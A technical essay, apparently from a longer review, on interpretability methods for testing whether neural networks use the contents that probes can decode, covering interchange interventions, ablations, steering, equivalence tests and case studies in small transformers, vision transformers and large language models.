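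### Replacing or adding a content

An interchange intervention tests whether the output follows the content. The researcher runs the model on a second text, such as one in which Anna lives in Madrid, and copies part of the resulting activation into the original run. If h is the original activation and s is the one from the second text, the possible edits are

- whole activation: h′ = s
- subspace: h′ = h + Q(s − h), where Q keeps only the chosen directions
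- single direction: h′ = h + [(s − h)·a]a, where a has length one

Replacing the whole activation tests whether anything that differs between the two texts matters at that position. The narrower edits test whether one pattern matters. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, applied the single-direction formula to pairs such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which call for "is" and "are". They measured the effect as

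log [ p(is)/p(are) × p′(are)/p′(is) ]

where p is the probability before the edit and p′ the probability after it. A score of zero means that the edit did not change the odds.

The researcher can also add a direction v, which people often call steering:

h′ = h + αv

This tests whether later layers would respond if the pattern were stronger. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, choose the direction without a probe. They calculate which small change to the activation would most increase the difference between two words' scores, make that change, and repeat. They argue that a probe's boundary between two values may have little to do with how the model uses them.

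That is a fair criticism of probes, but an effect from such a direction is poor evidence of use. The direction was selected because it changes the output, and it would change the output even if the original activation contained nothing along it. Adding the pattern that represents Lisbon is more informative. If the model then starts answering "Lisbon", later layers can respond to that pattern, though they may not have responded to it at its original strength.

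### How well these edits work

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, checked whether edits to a model's activations do what researchers intend. They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door" and had it choose between a singular and a plural verb. The edits were meant to change the number of the subject, "boy", but not the number of "keys". Separately trained probes then read the number of each noun from the edited activation.

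Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the target. A replacement scores 1 if the probe becomes certain of the new value, and a removal scores 1 if the probe divides its probability equally between singular and plural. Selectivity measures how little the reading of "keys" changed. (Hewitt and Liang used the same word for a different measure.) Canby and colleagues combine completeness C and selectivity S into reliability:

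R = 2CS / (C + S)

In the last layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78, which gives a reliability of 0.46. A probe that remained 83.5 percent sure of one value after every removal would give the same completeness. AlterRep, which uses the same kind of classifiers but pushes the activation to the opposite value, had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72, which gives a reliability of 0.83. In layers 1 to 9, nonlinear replacement methods were the most reliable. No method was reliable in every layer, but replacement was more complete than removal in all of them.

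Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does badly because it creates activations that no real sentence would produce. English has no noun that is neither singular nor plural, so their probes were never trained on an activation without grammatical number. Some of the low score may therefore reflect how the probe behaves on strange inputs rather than information left in the activation. They also tested only one small model on one property with two values, and did not test LEACE. Even so, anyone claiming that a model doesn't use Lisbon should also show that the answer stays the same when Lisbon is replaced with Madrid.

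### An example with two numbers

A two-entry vector shows why the choice of edit matters. Let z be 1 if Anna lives in Lisbon and −1 if she lives in Madrid, and let h = (z, z).

In one network, the output is the first entry. A probe can decode z perfectly from the second entry, but setting that entry to zero or reversing its sign doesn't change the output, so the network doesn't use it.

In another network, two entries both equal z, and the output is the sign of their sum. Setting either entry to zero leaves a sum of z, so the output is still right. Setting both to zero leaves a sum of zero and no answer. A researcher who removed one entry at a time would wrongly conclude that the network used neither. Replacing one entry with −z would reveal the mistake, because the sum would again be zero.

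LEACE would set both entries to their average of zero and disrupt both networks. This would correctly show that each network uses z, but it would not show that the first network ignores one copy. The researcher therefore has to say whether the claim is about the content anywhere in the vector or about one particular pattern that carries it.

### Why a used content can look unused

Redundant copies are hard to avoid in a transformer. If a researcher erases Lisbon at the final position in layer 20, the word is still there at the start of the text, and attention in layer 21 can copy it forward again. To check for this, the researcher can rerun the probe at every later layer of the edited run. If its accuracy recovers, the researcher should erase the content in every layer and at all the positions that carry it, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. This does more damage, so it needs a control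 that removes the same number of random directions at the same positions and layers.

Later layers can also compensate for an edit, which researchers call self-repair. A component that contributes little in a normal run may contribute more when an earlier one fails. Rescaling can have a similar effect, because it enlarges what remains of a vector after part of it is removed. Suppose the Lisbon pattern normally adds 2.0 to the score of some word, and later layers add an extra 1.7 once it is gone. The score falls by only 0.3, although the model used the pattern. To detect this, the researcher can repeat the edit while holding the outputs of the later components at their unedited values. If the score now falls by 2.0, those components had been compensating. Holding every later layer fixed would also block normal effects that pass through them, so it is better to test suspected compensators separately.

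The edit may also follow the wrong direction, even when the probe is perfect. Suppose the activation is (z + n, n), where n varies from text to text for unrelated reasons. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives z, so the ideal probe reads along (1, −1). If later layers add the two entries, they get z + 2n, which depends on z. But an interchange along the probe's direction raises one entry by as much as it lowers the other, so the sum doesn't change.

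Arora and colleagues found large differences of this kind in a real language model, Pythia-1B, when they compared several ways of finding the direction. Interchanges along an ordinary probe's direction had an average effect of 3.66. The effect was only 0.29 for linear discriminant analysis, a standard classification method that accounts for other variation in the activation, and 0.03 for a random direction. A researcher who used only discriminant analysis might have concluded that the model hardly used these properties. Researchers should therefore try several directions and also replace the whole activation.

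Saturated outputs also hide effects. If the score of "Oslo" exceeds that of its only serious rival by 10, its probability is 99.995 percent. Reducing the lead to 8 lowers the probability only to 99.97 percent, although the odds fall by a factor of more than seven. Researchers should therefore report log odds as well as probabilities, and include texts on which the model is less certain.

Opposite effects can cancel out in an average. If an edit raises the probability of "Oslo" by 10 percentage points in half of the texts and lowers it by 10 in the other half, the average change is zero. The researcher should therefore report the average absolute change and count how many answers changed in each direction. Since almost any edit changes the output slightly, the researcher should compare these figures with those for random edits of the same size.

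Finally, the researcher may have tested too few behaviours. The masked primes in Dehaene and Naccache's experiments seemed to have no effect until the experimenters measured response times. Before seeing any results, the researcher should therefore decide which general uses and narrow effects to test.

### Why an unused content can look used

An edit can change the output only because it produces an activation unlike those that normally occur in the model. Later layers may then behave oddly whether or not they use the content. The random-direction control in amnesic probing was a check for this, and INLP failed it in two of the three cases that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested. Copying activations from real texts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a component from one text may never normally occur with the rest of another. It helps to compare the edit with a random change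 of the same size in the same place. It also helps to check whether the output changes to the particular answer that the new content implies, because general disruption would rarely produce that answer.

In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described a more misleading case, in which an interchange activates a pathway that is dormant on normal inputs. Suppose the activation is (z, 0), where z carries the content. Later layers read only the second entry, which is zero in every normal run, so the content is unused.

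Now suppose the researcher replaces z = −1 with z = 1 along the diagonal direction a = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0). The formula for a single direction gives

h′ = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second entry is now 1, and the output changes. The edit has used the variation in an entry that no later layer reads to change the second entry, which normally never varies. The model appears to use z, and the output may even change to the expected answer.

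Replacing the whole activation exposes the error. It gives (1, 0), which has no effect because the second entry is still zero. A subspace edit with a much larger effect than the whole replacement is therefore suspicious. The researcher can also split the direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, then swap each separately. In this example, neither swap has an effect.

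Directions trained to change the output carry a particular risk of this kind. One such method, distributed alignment search, adjusts a direction until swapping along it makes the model give the desired answer. Its average effect on Pythia-1B was 10.74, almost three times the probe's. But Arora and colleagues found that the method could also make models follow arbitrary rules they had never learned. When they corrected for this, the trained direction scored 3.34 and the probe 4.24.

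### When no effect means no use

An ordinary significance test cannot show that a content is unused. It assumes that the edit has no effect and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. Data from a small or noisy experiment often won't contradict it, even if the edit does have an effect.

An equivalence test reverses the usual assumption and takes use as the null hypothesis. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would count as use, and then runs two one-sided tests to see whether the data rule out effects at least that large in either direction. At the usual 5 percent level, both tests rule out such effects when the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between the negative and positive margins.

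Suppose the margin is one percentage point either way in the probability of "Oslo". Replacing Lisbon with Madrid lowers that probability by 0.2 points on average, and the changes vary among texts with a standard deviation of 5 points. The conclusion then depends on the number of texts (all these figures are invented):

| Texts | 90 percent interval for the average change, in points | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
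|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −1.91 to 1.51 | No effect found | Fails, since the effect could exceed the margin |
| 400 | −0.61 to 0.21 | No effect found | Passes |
| 40,000 | −0.24 to −0.16 | Clear effect | Passes |

The ordinary test detects no effect with 25 texts because the experiment is too small. With 40,000 texts, it detects a real effect, but one smaller than the researcher had decided would matter. The calculation assumes that the texts are independent, so 400 versions of the same few sentences would not count as 400 texts.

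The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the results, because almost any null result can pass if the margin is wide enough. General uses and narrow effects need separate margins, because a losing content may still have narrow effects.

A null result also needs a positive control, a case in which the same edit should work. When the question is about Anna's city instead, replacing Lisbon with Madrid might lower the probability of "Lisbon" by 60 points. A change of less than one point in the text about Ben would then be informative. If the edit barely changed the answer about Anna either, the researcher may have chosen the wrong direction. Since the model may build a different Lisbon pattern for the new question, a second control should keep the original text and replace the Oslo pattern at the same layer and position. If this doesn't change the answer either, the edit may have come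 too late to affect it.

### A test with three possible answers

In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) built small language models with a shared workspace to test whether the models use what the workspace broadcasts. Each model has four modules: one stores who holds each object, another stores where each person is, and the other two store no facts. The modules write packets of information, which compete for weight in a shared message that all four receive. The module that answers a question can draw on this message, but the output step cannot read the workspace directly.

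Answering "Where is the football?" requires facts from two modules. Four models answered 98 percent of such questions correctly, and zeroing the broadcast lowered their accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points. But this drop doesn't show what the broadcast message contributed. The first module might have sent the name of the person holding the football, which the second used to look up a location, or it might have sent the answer itself for the second to pass on. Ordinary interchange interventions often can't distinguish these cases, because both would produce the same new answer.

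He and Wu therefore chose pairs of inputs for which each possibility would produce a different answer. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the donor input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They copied the first module's packet from the donor run into the original run. If the second module does not use the packet, the answer should still be "room". If it relays the donor's answer, the answer should be "kitchen". If it combines the name Bill with its own record of where people are, the answer should be "hospital", which is not the correct answer for either input.

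The models gave this combined answer in 97.2 percent of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4 percent without the transplant. General disruption is unlikely to explain such a specific change. To check that the test could also detect relaying, He and Wu built two networks that could only relay and two that had to combine. The test identified the right process in all 4,096 cases.

To find out how the packet had its effect, they left the donor's packet in place and restored the second module's original memory queries. The original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Installing only the queries that the packet had produced reproduced the transplant's output equally often. The packet had therefore worked by changing which record the second module looked up. In another version, one packet went to three modules that knew people's locations, colours and access rights. All three gave their own combined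 answers in 84 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent normally. This is closer to a broadcast than a change in a single answer would be.

Other versions of the network gave different results:

| Network | Correct in a normal run | Correct with the broadcast zeroed | Result of the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | 2,006 of 2,048 | 488 | Combined answer in 1,990 |
| Trained to relay | 511 of 512 | 45 | Donor's answer in 511 |
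| One module reads all the facts | 2,048 of 2,048 | 2,048 | No output changed |
| Two routes between modules | 727 of 1,024 | 699 | 210 outputs moved to the combined answer |
| Equal weights for all packets | 2,001 of 2,048 | 495 | Combined answer in 1,835 |

(For the relaying network, He and Wu transplanted three packets instead of one. For the network in which one module reads everything, they transplanted the whole broadcast.)

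In the network in which one module reads all the facts, the modules did not use the workspace, but the output step did. Zeroing the broadcast to the modules, replacing it, or adding matched noise to it changed nothing. When He and Wu zeroed the workspace at the point where the output step reads it, 405 answers became wrong. Without this last test, the network would have seemed a convincing case of non-use.

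In the two-route case, He and Wu added a second connection between the modules that held the facts, and trained two models with the workspace switched off on half of the examples. These models lost only 22 and 6 of 512 correct answers when the workspace was zeroed. Someone unaware of the second connection would probably have concluded that the workspace hardly mattered. Yet the transplant moved 76 and 134 outputs to the combined answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random changes of the same size. The models had learned to manage with an empty workspace but still used its contents when there were any. Filling the workspace with a message from an unrelated input made them lose 96 and 84 answers, so the choice of ablation also affected how important the workspace appeared.

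He and Wu also tried the test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary transformer. The model named a person and then looked up that person's locker code in a list. Transplanting the name raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. The effect was much less complete than in the purpose-built models, even though He and Wu already knew where to find the name. To use the test on an unknown content, researchers would first have to find both the pattern that carries it and the part of the network that might read it.

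The design could be adapted to Anna's city. Suppose Anna lives in Lisbon in the original text, which gives Lisbon the code 4 and Madrid the code 9. In the donor text, she lives in Madrid, which has the code 2. After a transplant of the donor's city pattern into the original, a model asked for the code of Anna's city should answer 4 if it does not use the pattern, 2 if it repeats the donor's answer and 9 if it combines the new city with the original list. An answer of 9 would be the positive control. If the same transplant had no effect on a question about Ben, this would be good evidence that the model was not using Anna's city to answer that question.

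The network with equal weights matters most for claims about competition because its packets could not compete. He and Wu fixed each packet's weight at one fifth and gave the last fifth to an empty option. Transplanting one packet then produced fewer combined answers, but transplanting three produced 2,001, as many as in the main models. Competition may have played little part even where the weights were learned. In similar models with less training, the module that supplied the missing fact received 96 to 99.5 percent of the weight on average at the step where He and Wu made the transplant, and the weights hardly varied across inputs. The test can therefore show that a network uses a broadcast content even when no rival could have displaced it.

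## Contents found to be decodable but unused in trained networks

He and Wu designed their networks' modules, so they knew where to look for each content. Several groups have combined probes with interventions in networks without designed modules, and found decodable contents that seemed to have little or no effect on the output. Most of these contents probably didn't lose a competition, because a simpler explanation fits the evidence at least as well.

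### A quotient that the model does not pass on

The clearest case comes from arithmetic. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The input gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from zero at the right. In base 16, for instance, 255 has two digits that are each worth 15, so the answer is 15 for positions 0 and 1, and 00 for position 2. In general,

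answer = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod B means taking the remainder after division by B. The obvious method is to work out Bᴰ, divide N by it, round down and take the remainder. Three 10-layer models with different random starting weights answered an average of 99.83 percent of questions correctly, for combinations of N and B that were not in their training data.

Linear probes made the models appear to use the obvious method. At the position in the prompt that holds D, a probe predicted the quotient N / Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The same kind of linear formula applied directly to N, B and D gave an R² of only 0.50.

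Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions use from the D position. They replaced everything that attention could bring from there, at every layer, with the corresponding values from a second question. When the second question differed only in N, or only in B, the models always kept their original answer. When it differed only in D, the models switched to the second question's answer 99.84 percent of the time. The output positions were therefore using only the digit position from there, not a quotient. The quotient depends on N, B and D, so if they had been using it, changing N or B should also have changed answers.

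This test is stronger than erasing a probe's direction because Darade and Thorat replaced everything on the route, so they did not have to guess which direction carried the quotient. The change in D was also a positive control. But they counted only changed answers, so they could have missed small shifts in probability.

The quotient at the D position is probably a by-product. Probes could already predict it fairly well in networks with random weights, and training closed at most about a third of the gap between that baseline and perfect prediction. A search for the attention links the models needed also suggested that information about N, B and D travels to the output positions mostly by separate routes. With only about 20 percent of the candidate links, the models answered 93.4 percent of questions correctly.

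Darade and Thorat did not fully work out what happens at the output positions. The models may calculate a quotient there, in which case they would use the content but not the copy of it at the D position. There is no sign that a competing representation kept the models from using that copy, or that later layers could have read it.

### Contents that researchers read too late

A network may also have finished using a content by the time researchers test it. This may have happened in a study of nested brackets, a simple model of how phrases nest inside sentences. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences such as "([{}])", with 20 to 40 types of bracket. Each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open. In the main test, the models almost always predicted the right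 closing bracket when its partner was at least 10 positions back.

Sharma and colleagues also probed the activations for depth, which is the number of brackets currently open, and distance, which is how far apart two brackets are in the tree formed by the nesting. In one of the basic models, the probe's predictions of depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values. For distance, the correlation was only 0.35 and the R² was −0.17, which is worse than guessing the average, so distance was weakly decodable at best.

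Removing depth from the activations did not lower accuracy. Removing the eight directions most closely tied to distance lowered it by 1.5 percentage points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. Blocking attention to the bracket that needed closing lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random attention link.

Depth and distance could be by-products, or the model could have used them before they were removed. Sharma and colleagues trained their probes on activations from the final layer, and found that the model finishes retrieving the matching bracket at that layer's attention step. If depth or distance had helped attention find the bracket, removing them afterwards would not show it.

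Sharma and colleagues suspect that the model uses these directions in this way. When they removed the distance probe's directions from the vectors that attention compares, the share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 or more, from nearly 1. But they removed 8 to 32 directions in a model whose activations have only 64 entries, and they do not report the effect of removing random directions. Since random removals were so damaging elsewhere, the drop is only weak evidence that the content was used earlier.

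The main test measured only whether the model closed distant brackets with the right type, but depth might also matter for other predictions. The training sequences had a maximum depth, at which the next bracket had to be a closing one, and a sequence could end only when no brackets were open. A model that tracks depth could therefore predict when a bracket must close and when the sequence may end.

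The researchers also trained four similar models to match a verb to its subject. In three of them, blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth had a redundant route through its first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they blocked this attention in both layers.

Timing matters in image models too. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count between 1 and 10 black shapes, and it reached 100 percent accuracy. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. It produces its answer from an additional summary token.

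In the final layers, a probe could decode the total count with over 90 percent accuracy from a patch containing a shape. It could also decode the count from the summary token by the middle layers. Huang and Chang then copied activations between pairs of images with different counts. Copying a shape's patch in the final layers did not change the model's answer, and neither did copying the summary token in the middle layers.

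The architecture partly explains the result for the patches. The model reads its answer from the summary token, so after the last attention step nothing can carry information from the patches to the output. Patches did affect the answer earlier in the network. In one test, both images contained the same square, but only one also contained a rectangle. Copying the square's patch from the two-shape image into the one-shape image at the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2, although the probe could read the count only poorly there. In this model, patches no longer affected the answer once the count was easy to decode.

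The count in the summary token is more likely a redundant copy. After Huang and Chang replaced it in a middle layer, the patches still held information from the original image, which later layers could use to restore the original count. Huang and Chang also suspect that attention is still writing to the summary token at this stage, but they call this account preliminary.

### When the probe's direction is not the model's direction

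The previous cases concern where and when a model uses a content. Another difficulty is that a probe's direction usually combines several patterns, and the model may depend on only some of them.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was under instructions to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a few of its 16,384 learned directions, called features. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and again by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

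They then removed groups of features and counted how many answers changed:

| Features removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| 16 near the top of both rankings | 13 percent |
| 54 near the top of both rankings | 27 percent |
| The same number, near the top of the probe's ranking only | 6 percent |
| The same number, chosen at random | 1 percent |

Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading much more than removing the shared ones did. A probe can therefore depend heavily on features that have little influence on the model's answer.

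The model did use the probe-only features, however, since removing them changed about six times as many answers as removing random features. The gap between shared and probe-only features was also smaller (12.2 percent against 8.5 percent) on statements that Tiwari and colleagues had not used to make the rankings. Some features may have had little effect because they were rarely active, which the probe ranking did not take into account. Removing features selected with activity taken into account changed 17.6 percent of answers. The model does use information about truth, so these results are evidence about which parts of a probe's direction matter, not an example of unused content.

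A probe's direction may also be a poor way to influence a model. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested this during training, using public checkpoints of six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At every size, probes could decode the target properties almost perfectly after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. At that stage, the largest model's own answers carried almost no information about the properties, but they carried a lot by the end of training.

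Xun added each probe's direction to the activations and measured how far the intended answer led the next most likely one. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, the effect was within the range produced by random directions. In the other five, the effect was harmful four times and helpful once. Chance would produce about two results outside that range, so the one helpful result is weak evidence that adding the direction had started to help.

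The null steering results do not show that the properties are unused, because adding a direction does not test whether the model needs the pattern it already has, and later layers may not use the probe's direction. Xun accepts that the results do not rule out steering. The properties were decodable so early in training that they may be by-products that were easy to recover from the input, but the results would also fit a model that uses the properties along a different direction from the probe's.

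*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* has the opposite problem, because an edit seemed to show that the model used a content. The paper studies a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays chess without searching ahead. The content is whether a piece is pinned, meaning it cannot move without exposing its king to attack. A linear probe identified pins better than several baselines, including an untrained model.

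Changing the activations along the pin direction altered the model's evaluation of the position, but an equal change along another, nearly perpendicular direction altered it more. That second direction represents whether a king is in line with a piece such as a rook or bishop, which is a broader property than a pin. The effect may therefore have had little to do with pins in particular. The model's recommended move also rarely changed, so whether the pin direction seems to matter depends on which output one measures. These results don't show whether the model uses information about pins in some other way or only represents it as a by-product.

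### A correct answer that the model does not give

In the studies so far, nobody has proposed a specific content that might have displaced the unused one. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, describe a case with an obvious candidate. They asked language models yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, based on texts that contradict common sense. For example, a text might describe a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The correct answer depends on the text, but the model has presumably learned the opposite from its training data.

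Ding and Zhang trained a probe on questions where the text agreed with common sense and then tested it on 80 questions where it did not. In all eight models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe identified the answer that the text supported at least 96.9 percent of the time. The models themselves answered 35 to 52.5 percent of the questions correctly.

Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the right answer but revert to common sense when they reply. The first claim is plausible, but the scores do not fit the second very well. Common sense always gives the wrong answer on these questions, so a model that always followed it would score zero. A score near 50 percent could mean that the model follows common sense about half the time, or that its yes-or-no answers depend little on either the text or common sense.

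There is some evidence that the models use the encoded direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, Ding and Zhang measured how much the model's next-word probabilities differed between paired prompts, using 30 pairs that differed in which event was the cause and which the effect. Removing the direction from a late layer shrank this difference by 96.3 percent, while removing a random direction hardly changed it. The direction therefore affects the model's output, at least for these pairs. But the pairs came from questions that agreed with common sense, and the model might treat the direction differently when text and common sense conflict. Erasing the answer with LEACE shrank the difference by only 21.6 percent, so much of the 96.3 percent reduction may come from something else that lies along the same direction.

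Ding and Zhang also moved the activations along this direction on the questions that contradict common sense, which changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. They say they failed to detect an effect with a limited sample, and do not claim that there is none. Replacing the whole activation with one from a matched common-sense question had a much larger effect, correcting 57 percent of the 42 answers that the model had got wrong. Because this replaced all the content in the activation, it cannot show which content made the difference.

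Among these studies, the text's answer is the best candidate for a representation that lost an internal competition, because it has a plausible rival in the common-sense answer. But the same errors would occur if a circuit suppressed the text's answer only locally, just before the output. The model might then still be able to use that answer when explaining the fictional world or making a choice within it. None of these tests weakens the common-sense answer while leaving the text's answer unchanged, so they cannot show that one displaced the other.

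### The same word in four tasks

The studies above mostly test a single kind of answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues instead kept the content the same and changed the task, which shows more clearly what it means for a content to be unused. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. For each passage, they set four kinds of task:

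- Report: name the language of the passage.
- Flexible inference: answer a question that depends on the language, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it.
- Continuation: write the next part of the passage.
- Anomaly detection: say whether the passage switches to another language partway through.

For a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens at similar rates in all four tasks. The researchers then replaced the lens pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at every token of the question. The model now said "French" when it was asked to name the language. Its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for an author, and from the peseta to the franc when it was asked for the currency used before the euro. Across the eight passages, the answers in the report and inference tasks changed to match the swapped-in language almost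 every time.

The swap had little effect on the other two tasks. The model continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. If it had used the swapped pattern to identify the main language, it should no longer have detected the French sentence as out of place.

The researchers had therefore found a pattern that was present in all four tasks but used in only two. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens throughout, so this isn't a case of a representation losing an internal competition. If the lens does show the contents of a workspace, "Spanish" had already entered it. The model could also use the word in several ways, naming the language or drawing inferences from it when the task called for that. Nothing suggests that a competing representation blocked the word during the other two tasks.

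Those tasks still depended on the passage's language, but the model could get that information elsewhere. The swap covered only the question, so the Spanish words of the passage kept their original activations and the model could still attend to them. Gurnee and colleagues also think that information about the language outside the J-space guides these tasks. The best explanation is therefore that the model has several copies of this information, and only some tasks use the copy in the lens pattern. The researchers did not remove the copies one at a time, so this experiment does not show which other copy the model used.

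A second experiment concerned information that the lens did not always show. Gurnee and colleagues used 11 passages whose lines were all about the same length. The model either continued the passage with suitable line breaks, gave the number of characters in a line, or gave the first letter of that number. It did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial.

When the model only had to continue the passage, the lens showed almost no numbers. In one example, when the model had to report the line length, numbers appeared at 20 positions and it answered "46". When it had to give only the first letter of that number, "F", numbers appeared at even more positions. Swapping the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the two answers to "65" and "S", but not where the model broke its lines.

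That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the swap exchanges one number's pattern for another's and so can do little when neither pattern is active. The model's behaviour is better evidence. The model needed some information about line length to break its lines in the right places, and this information did not appear in the lens as a number. The content was therefore already in use, and it becomes available for report and inference when the question requires it.

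Information about line length is the closest any of these studies comes to a preconscious content. It controls one narrow behaviour and is missing from the readout, but it can become generally available. This happens because the question changes, not because a rival is removed. The model may not express the length as a number until the task requires it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

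A content can seem unused because researchers chose the wrong task. In one experiment, sentences implied a country without naming it, for instance by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. Removing the pattern for "France" from the earlier layers of the proposed workspace barely affected the model's ability to name the country. But when the researchers asked for a country that the sentence did not describe, the removal made the model about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake. The model therefore needed the pattern in those layers to avoid saying "France", even though it could say the word without it.

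### What these studies leave out

The most likely explanation differs from case to case, and for several contents the existing experiments cannot settle the matter:

| Content that seemed unused | Most likely explanation | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Quotient at the digit position | By-product | Look for a quotient at the output positions and replace it there |
| Depth of nested brackets | Already used, or used by an untested behaviour | Remove depth before the last attention step, and measure when the model expects brackets to close |
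| Count in the last layer's image patches | Already used, with no route left to the output | Replace all the patches together in each earlier layer |
| Count in the image model's summary token | Redundant copy | Replace it and block later attention to the patches |
| Truth features that only the probe favours | Weakly used, or by-products | Remove only features that are active in the statement being tested |
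| Target properties in Pythia | Unclear | Replace the content with its value from a matched text |
| Pinned chess pieces | Unclear | Compare positions that differ only in whether a piece is pinned |
| Causal answer supported by the text | Used in part, possibly with local suppression | Weaken the common-sense answer and test several uses |
| Name of the language during continuation | Redundant copy | Change the language information in the passage as well |
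| Line length during continuation | Used outside the J-space | Find and change the pattern that controls the line breaks |

None of these studies both identifies a rival and shows that weakening it brings the unused content into general use. Ding and Zhang's study includes a plausible rival but doesn't test whether it occupies a shared channel. Gurnee and colleagues test several uses of the same content, but that content is either already in the proposed workspace or enters it when the question changes.

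The smaller networks could not provide this evidence without a different design. The bracket, counting and number-base models each perform one task, so they have no separate abilities to report a content, reason from it and base a choice on it. A content in such a network may be unused, but it cannot be excluded from general use because the network has no general uses for it. Large language models have these abilities, so they are better places to look for a content that lost an internal competition.

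Some of the null results also come from small samples. In an experiment with 20 pairs of images, replacing an activation changed none of the answers, but the true rate of change could still be as high as 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. With eight passages, it could be as high as 31 percent. These studies can rule out a content that controls nearly every answer, but they could easily miss the narrow effects that a losing content might still have.

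## How to show that a rival displaced the content

To show that a rival displaced the content, a researcher has to change the conditions of their competition without changing the content itself. Conflicts between a text and a remembered fact are convenient for this because both are relevant to the same question. Suppose a text says the Colosseum is in Vienna, and the model answers accordingly, even though it has also recalled that the Colosseum is in Rome. The researcher would then need to test whether "Vienna" kept "Rome" from being used.

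### Four manipulations

| Manipulation | If a rival displaced the content | If something else explains the disuse |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the rival by degrees | Several uses of the content return at about the same point | A by-product never comes into use. With local suppression, only one use returns |
| Remove the rival | The content takes over in naming, inference and choice | The model gives some third answer, or finds the same answer by another route |
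| Ask a later question that needs the content | The same activation now affects the answer | A by-product still has no effect, but a content that was merely irrelevant also comes into use |
| Fill the channel with unrelated contents | General uses suffer and narrow effects remain, even without the original rival | Suppression between two particular contents stays the same. A general disturbance also harms the narrow effects |

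Researchers can vary the strength of two contents without editing the model. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London". How often the country and the city appeared in the training data strongly affected which answer the models gave. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a fact's popularity lowers the odds of following a contradicting text by 31 to 40 percent.

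But famous cities differ from obscure ones in many other ways, so it is cleaner to scale the rival's pattern inside the network. If r is the rival's direction, with length one, then

h′ = h − (1 − α)(r·h)r

leaves the activation unchanged when α is 1 and removes everything along r when α is 0. The patterns for Rome and Vienna probably overlap, since both stand for cities. The researcher should therefore make r perpendicular to the Rome direction, or weakening Vienna will weaken Rome too.

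Changing the question shows that the model can use the content, but not that a rival had displaced it. The change may also remove only part of the rival's interference. *Task Matters* (2025) found that a contradicting text still lowers performance when the task requires only remembered knowledge.

Loading the channel with unrelated content tests whether the channel is general. Rome and Vienna might compete only within a circuit for cities, which a violin or a sum should not affect. Dehaene and Naccache suggest asking a model to hold two concepts in mind, and they mention that Claude's arithmetic gets moderately worse while it holds one. They also estimate that the J-space contains about six coherent ideas in total, so one extra concept may be too small a load.

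### Changing only the question

Transformers that process text from left to right allow a comparison that is impossible in people. The text "Anna lives in Lisbon. Ben lives in Oslo." can be followed by either "Anna's city is" or "Ben's city is". Information never flows back to earlier positions, so the vector at "Lisbon" is identical in both runs at every layer, apart from rounding errors.

A researcher can therefore measure the content once, edit it once and then ask as many questions as they like. If replacing Lisbon with Madrid at that earlier position changes the answer about Anna to "Madrid", later parts of the network can use that activation. Working at the earlier position avoids a problem with the final position, where the model might build a new Lisbon pattern for each question. The closest human experiment presents a cue after the stimulus has gone, but the cue may alter the memory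 trace it is meant to test.

The model processed "Lisbon" before it had any information about the question, so the question can't have made Lisbon lose the competition at that position. Putting the question first would let it influence how the model processes the text, but the activations would then differ between questions.

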